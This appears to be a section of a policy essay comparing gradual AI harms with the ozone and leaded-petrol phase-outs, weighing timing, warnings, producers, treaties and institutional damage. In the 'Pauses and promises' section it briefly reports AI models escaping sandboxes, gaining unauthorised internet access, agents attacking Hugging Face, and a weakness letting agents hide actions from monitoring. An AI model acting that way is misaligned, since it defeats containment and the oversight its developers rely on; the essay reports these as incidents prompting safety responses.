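The comparison is weaker for disempowerment. Molina and Rowland said which gas would do the damage, by what reaction and roughly how much would build up, so other scientists knew what to measure and could have proved them wrong. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism, but they do not predict how much any particular measure will change or by when. Their argument is consistent with a fall in labour's share of income, but also with a share that stays steady for several years.

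## Whether gradual AI harms would be acted on in time and reversed

Economists noticed the shortage of young workers in AI-exposed jobs within three years of ChatGPT's release, but noticing a harm does not stop it. American officials heard that leaded petrol was dangerous before it went on sale, and half a century passed before they limited it nationally. An optimist about gradual AI harms therefore has to show more than that people are watching. The argument needs four premises:

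1. Slow harms leave time to act.
2. Warnings reach people who have the power to act.
3. Those people can make producers change.
4. Societies can undo the damage afterwards.

The premises can partly make up for one another. Let L be the time a society takes to act, and T the time before the damage becomes permanent. Correction works if

L < T

A slow harm leaves more time to act, and clear warnings and willing producers speed up the response. If the damage heals by itself, there is no deadline, and even a late response succeeds. The ozone treaty took 13 years, which was soon enough because the ozone layer rebuilds itself. A toddler breathing leaded exhaust in 1965 had a few years before the damage became permanent, and the first American limit on lead in fuel was eight years away.

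### Two clocks

METR, an American research group that tests AI systems, rates them by how long skilled people need for the same tasks. It looks for the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. In March 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, about the most that METR's tasks can measure. Anthropic estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months, and Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar figure. The 13 years from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol would hold

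13 × 12 / 4 = 39

such doublings. They would turn 16 hours into about a billion years, so the trend cannot last that long. The calculation mainly shows that nobody can foresee what AI will do after a delay like that. A more useful comparison is the 28 months from the report of the ozone hole to the treaty. They hold seven doublings, which would turn 16 hours into about 2,000, roughly what one person works in a year.

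Firms adopt AI much more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using it had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

| Measure | Time to double | Doublings in 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| CFC use before 1974 | 7 years | 1.8 |
| Share of US firms using AI, at its recent rate | 2.3 years | 2.2 at most, because the share cannot pass 100% |
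| Length of task an AI system can complete | 4 months | 39 |

AI adoption is growing more slowly than task length, but about three times as fast as CFCs did. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds that a firm uses them, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor in each equal period. As the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent, the odds rose from 0.22 to 0.28, a factor of 1.28 in eight months. If that continued, half of firms would use AI in a little over three years and 97 per cent after 13, though eight months is a short record to project from. Still, by the time a government as slow as the ozone negotiators regulated AI, nearly every firm would probably rely on it.

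The relevant timescale depends on how the harm arises. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, which took about forty years to show up clearly in productivity because owners had to rebuild their factories around it. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists several "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic effect, as companies have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulators. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the large effects would come over decades, not months or years.

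If he is right, gradual harms will follow adoption, and governments will have time to act. But in his World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, he advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Faster diffusion would give governments less time to act.

Critics accept the slow start but dispute what follows from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual beginning does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) discusses people who expect AI to soon do most of the work of building better AI, and the world to change radically soon afterwards. As his title suggests, he thinks they are right about the direction, though they could still be wrong about the speed and scale. Narayanan himself says, in a lecture published as *What will be left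 for us to work on?* (2026), that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break in the trend, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

The evidence on jobs does not fit either clock neatly. The 19 per cent gap in young people's employment opened while only about a fifth of American firms reported using AI. A few large employers may account for the gap, since they adopt new software earlier than small firms, or AI may be only part of the cause. If AI is most of the cause, harm can come quickly even when adoption is slow.

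Slow AI harms would plausibly leave time to act, provided AI does not begin to speed up its own development. But time alone achieves little. American officials had decades to act on leaded fuel, and for most of that time nobody in government was studying whether it was harmful.

### Being heard

Warnings about both chemicals reached the right people early. Congress heard evidence on CFCs within six months of Molina and Rowland's paper, and the Public Health Service received its first letter about lead in 1922. Warnings about AI have spread further. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter on international cooperation, cites an internal UN report for the claim that almost two-thirds of the leaders at the General Assembly in September 2026 raised AI in their speeches. The UN has also set up an independent scientific panel on AI.

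People inside the AI industry have also spoken out, which hardly anyone at Ethyl did. Nearly 1,400 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. His post received 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

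Nearly all these warnings concern sudden dangers. Coxon was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set capability thresholds at which a model needs extra caution. A model below all of these thresholds can still cause gradual harm, for example if a generation of programmers relies on it and learns too little.

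Governments may also need a shock before they act. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly support this. OpenAI slowed its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after parents had sued over the suicides of teenagers who confided in chatbots. The law requires companies to remind children every three hours to take a break. It came less than three years after ChatGPT, far faster than any limit on lead, but legislators needed identifiable victims before they would act.

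Gradual harms do not usually produce a crisis, although the ozone hole came close to being one. Regulators can act without one, as the EPA did in 1982 when a blood survey led it to tighten its lead limits. The survey was enough because the agency was already reviewing a rule to which the results directly applied. The nearest equivalent for AI would be monthly figures on young workers arriving while a legislature was debating a bill about training them. Such figures exist, but there are few pending rules for them to influence.

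### Few firms, one product

Few companies make the most capable AI systems, just as few made CFCs. According to the Korea Times, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 and the European Union 5. When Tom Dlal praised the Montreal Protocol in an online post for Ozone Day, one commenter answered that CFCs had been an exceptionally easy problem, with few factories and simple substitutes. Another replied that a handful of AI laboratories, all in one country, would not be much harder to pause for a while. Chinese companies have since narrowed the gap, so the leading laboratories are no longer all in one country.

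How much the producers stand to lose matters more than how many there are. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas Ethyl depended mainly on its lead additive and fought the EPA in court. Google and Meta, which have other large businesses, look more like DuPont in this respect, while OpenAI and Anthropic look more like Ethyl. The AI companies also spend money on politics, though not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from investors, OpenAI's president and others, supports candidates who oppose strict rules on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposite side in February 2026, whereas no maker of tetraethyl lead ever paid for a campaign to regulate it.

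Harmful uses of AI are sometimes harder to replace than CFCs were. Refrigerators with a new gas still kept food cold, so customers lost nothing they valued when CFCs were phased out. With AI, the harm is sometimes the same thing as the benefit. If a firm buys an AI system so that it can employ fewer beginners, no other product would give it that saving while keeping the beginners in work. Harm to skills is easier to avoid, at least in tutoring, where a less harmful substitute already exists. The version of the chatbot that gave Turkish pupils hints instead of answers removed most of the damage to their exam results.

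Customers may resist the change too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users felt they were losing a friend. Within days of their protests, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers, but it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By comparison, American drivers who widened their filler pipes to take leaded petrol were saving a few cents a gallon.

### Pauses and promises

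AI companies did stop some profitable work in 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

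OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published a review from earlier in the year in which they had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

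DuPont took 13 years to act on its promise about CFCs, so a pause within weeks is a large improvement. But the pauses were short, and each followed a security failure that embarrassed the company that paused and exposed it to lawsuits. None was a response to lost skills, missing jobs or emotional dependence. The company's interest matched the public's in these cases, but for gradual harms it often will not.

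Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and, as Semafor and Transformer reported, would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company's reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one careful company may only give the lead to a less careful one. But a firm pledge gives outsiders something to hold a company to. In 1988, three senators could quote DuPont's 1975 promise back to the company, which they could not have done if DuPont had withdrawn it.

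### What governments have done

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. This resembles what happened in 1926, when the government left research on leaded petrol to the industry.

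Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market. The code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act names four risks that makers of the most capable models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Of these, only manipulation is close to a gradual harm. In the United States, Illinois has a law on audits, which may eventually help if auditors examine the effects of using a model as well as its safety.

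The US government can move fast when it wants to. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, which forced the company to switch them off. Governments can therefore make producers change, both in law and in practice. But they have used this power for national security, where one ministry can decide that a threat exists, and nobody has that role for threats to entry-level jobs.

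Relations with China follow a similar pattern. In September the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expect to share methods for testing advanced models before release and have agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 20 November he added that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

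The day before, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump had told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026) of the technology. At the same meeting, Xi called for the two countries to deal with security risks together (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

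The Vienna Convention set no limits either, yet binding cuts in CFCs followed 30 months later, which gives some reason for optimism about the dialogue. But the ozone negotiators had already agreed to keep working on a protocol, and the United States wanted one. With AI, the largest producer rejects binding rules, and an incident channel will not pick up gradual harm that produces no distinct incidents.

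### Treaties on the Montreal model

Several writers have proposed AI treaties with the same parts as the ozone treaty, though many took nuclear agreements as their main model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties that limit AI above some threshold. Some would create a worldwide agency, while others would begin with a treaty between two countries, which may be easier to achieve soon.

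Most thresholds are set in terms of computing power, because it is easier to measure than danger. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international laboratory should build all advanced AI. Members would ban every other training run above about 10²⁴ calculations, though GPT-4 had probably already used about twenty times that many. They would also refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds chip production quotas, a worldwide chip register and trade restrictions for anyone who breaks the rules.

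The Montreal Protocol also had scientific panels and terms for leaving, both of which Finke (2026) considers in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He observes that no country has ever left the Vienna Convention or the Montreal Protocol, although members may do so after four years with a year's notice. For AI he recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If members cannot agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

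Finke would let members withdraw from the treaty on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He bases this figure on a hypothetical country outside the treaty that has just bought enough chips to catch up. The fastest builders have taken about four months to finish a large data centre, so members would have time to respond. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically catch up.

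Finke borrows the Vienna Convention's two stages but reverses them. Ozone loss was slow, so governments could do research first and set limits later. He thinks AI moves too fast for that, so he wants limits first and research on relaxing them later. The Montreal Protocol grew stricter over time, an approach that Mostafa Tolba, the former UN environment chief who helped to negotiate it, called "start and strengthen", according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express. Finke's treaty would instead start strict and loosen, so governments would have to accept its strictest limits before they had seen whether the others would comply. This is probably its greatest political weakness.

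A limit on computing power also wears out. A kilogram of CFC-12 destroyed as much ozone in 1992 as in 1987, but programmers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of calculations. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over Finke's five years, a model trained exactly at the limit would come to match one that had needed

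2^(60/8) ≈ 180

times as much at the start. Progress might slow under a treaty, because researchers test their ideas on large models. Finke agrees that such a limit would not stop AI from improving, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time.

Trade measures face a different difficulty. The ozone treaty let any country keep trading if it joined, but the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China to stay ahead of it, and a ban that applies whatever a country does gives it no reason to join an agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists these controls among the main disputes between the two countries. An agreement without the United States would not work either. In the simple model of the ozone treaty's trade ban, countries benefited from joining only once members made up more than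 half of the market, and all countries other than the United States together have about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity.

Checking compliance is less of an obstacle than people often suppose. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. The Korea Times contributor wants a slowdown first, to give time to build the means of verification.

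Limits on training may not address gradual harms, because they restrict the building of future systems, while gradual harms come from ordinary use. Finke expects that people would remain free to use systems at least as powerful as today's. Even if every country signed his treaty and kept to it, firms could still stop hiring beginners. The Montreal Protocol limited the gases that did the damage. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on how much work it may do, and no government has proposed one.

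Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which spreads defences across society. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Much of what they recommend would help society adapt to harms rather than correct them. That may be the right choice for a technology with large benefits, but adaptation has limits. Wearing sunscreen, for example, protects people from ultraviolet light without repairing the ozone layer.

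Rules about sudden dangers could help with gradual harms. A law against smog, for example, did much to remove lead from American petrol. Rules that let outside evaluators into AI companies to look for hacking could also give those evaluators access to records of ordinary use, which contain the data that economists lack.

### Undoing the damage

Some damage from AI would be easier to undo than the damage from CFCs or leaded fuel, because a company can switch off a model within hours, whereas CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century. Models whose makers have published their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are more like CFCs already in the air, because anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall them all.

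People take longer to recover. If for ten years a profession hires 19 per cent fewer beginners than it needs, it ends up with 19 per cent fewer people with up to ten years' experience, and no law can replace that experience quickly. The individuals who missed out may recover better than children exposed to lead. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9 per cent less at first, but the loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten. They recovered by moving to better employers once the economy improved. If AI keeps doing the junior work, there may be fewer such employers to move to.

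Reversal is easiest where people have kept using the older skill. Regroup Playbook describes a failure of the American air traffic network in November 2026, when bad data disrupted radar and radio links. Over four hours, controllers were able to land more than 3,500 aircraft because aviation authorities had written procedures in advance and made staff practise them. Few offices that hand their work to AI have comparable procedures or practice.

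### Damage to the people who do the correcting

Both phase-outs relied on institutions that the chemicals left more or less intact. Ozone loss did not impair the chemists studying it. Lead did reach the people who had to deal with it, but the courts, newspapers and agencies kept working. AI could weaken the institutions needed to correct its harms, because judges, reporters, officials and voters all use it to find information and to write.

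A small model shows why this would matter. Let H be the amount of harm, g the harm added each year, and r the harm that healthy institutions can remove each year. If each unit of harm reduces their capacity by a, then

dH/dt = g − (r − aH)

Take g = 2, r = 5 and a = 0.1. When H is 20, institutions remove 3 a year and the harm shrinks by 1. When H is 40, they can remove only 1, and the harm grows by 1. The turning point is

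H = (r − g)/a = 30

For ozone, a was zero, so institutions able to remove more than people added would succeed however late they began. If a is above zero, a late response can fail altogether.

Some early evidence supports each route by which AI might raise a. For the press, the Pew Research Center followed 900 Americans' web browsing in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of the searches that showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent of those that did not. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question, so they may not account for the whole difference. But newspapers that lose readers have less money to investigate anything, including AI.

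Government agencies may no longer be able to tell what the public thinks. In 2017 an American regulator asked for comments on internet rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many were easier to spot because they repeated the same text, but a language model can write each one differently.

Two American federal judges admitted in October 2025 that their staff had used AI in drafting rulings that contained serious errors. Both judges withdrew the rulings after lawyers pointed out the mistakes. The correction depended on someone reading the rulings closely enough to notice.

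In a study published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with the models changed people's political opinions, and the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The participants were paid to have these conversations, so the effect may be smaller in everyday life.

People who expect AI to develop slowly also take these dangers seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor include the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology. Grey and Segerie warn that sustained disinformation could break a society's shared sense of reality and make collective decisions impossible.

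### Replies to the disanalogy

Defenders of self-correction can answer that institutions were never perfect. The Bureau of Mines let General Motors approve its research on lead, and in 1982 the EPA's administrator reportedly promised not to enforce the rules. Correction still came because a geochemist with his own laboratory, an environmental law group, and a court that decided by one vote made up for these failures. Many countries also made their own decisions, so one government's failure did not bind the others.

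This reply is strong if the failures are independent. If four institutions each have an even chance of failing, all four fail together one time in 16. If they all rely on the same few AI systems, a single fault can affect every one of them, and the chance that all four fail rises towards one in two. A small number of companies supplying AI to courts, newsrooms and ministries may therefore be a warning sign.

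Another reply is that AI may strengthen the same institutions. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average among some 2,200 Americans who held one, and that the effect lasted at least two months. AI can also help a small newspaper read thousands of documents. In the equation, *a* would be negative if AI helped institutions more than it hurt them. Nobody has measured *a*, and its value may differ between a well-funded court and a local newspaper.

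Finally, damaged institutions can recover. Grey and Segerie consider the failure of democratic institutions under AI-driven disinformation a catastrophe from which societies can generally recover, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose influence permanently. Countries have rebuilt courts and a free press after dictatorships, which is evidence that recovery is possible. In all those cases, though, the rulers still needed people's work, and the disempowerment argument depends on whether rulers will continue to need it.

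The comparison comes out unevenly across the conditions that mattered in the two phase-outs:

| Condition | Ozone | Lead | Gradual AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before lasting damage | Decades | A few years for each child | Years to decades if harm follows adoption; unknown if AI speeds up its own development |
| Warnings reach officials | Within months | Before sales began | Yes, but mostly about sudden dangers |
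| Evidence that producers do not control | From the start | From the 1960s | Good for jobs, poor for dependence and influence |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes for the most capable systems, less so for models anyone can download |
| Producers can afford to stop | Yes | Not Ethyl | Not OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Less harmful substitute | Yes, mostly after regulation | Yes, with drawbacks | For some uses, such as tutoring |
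| Gain for a country that acts alone | Large for the US | Large | Unclear, and governments fear falling behind |
| Binding limits on the cause | 13 years after the warning | 51 years after the first letter to officials, 48 after Henderson's public warning | A few, such as rules on chatbots for children |
| Damage heals | Yes, over decades | Not in those exposed | Quickly for products, slowly for skills, unknown for influence |
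| Correcting institutions stay intact | Yes | Nearly | Uncertain |
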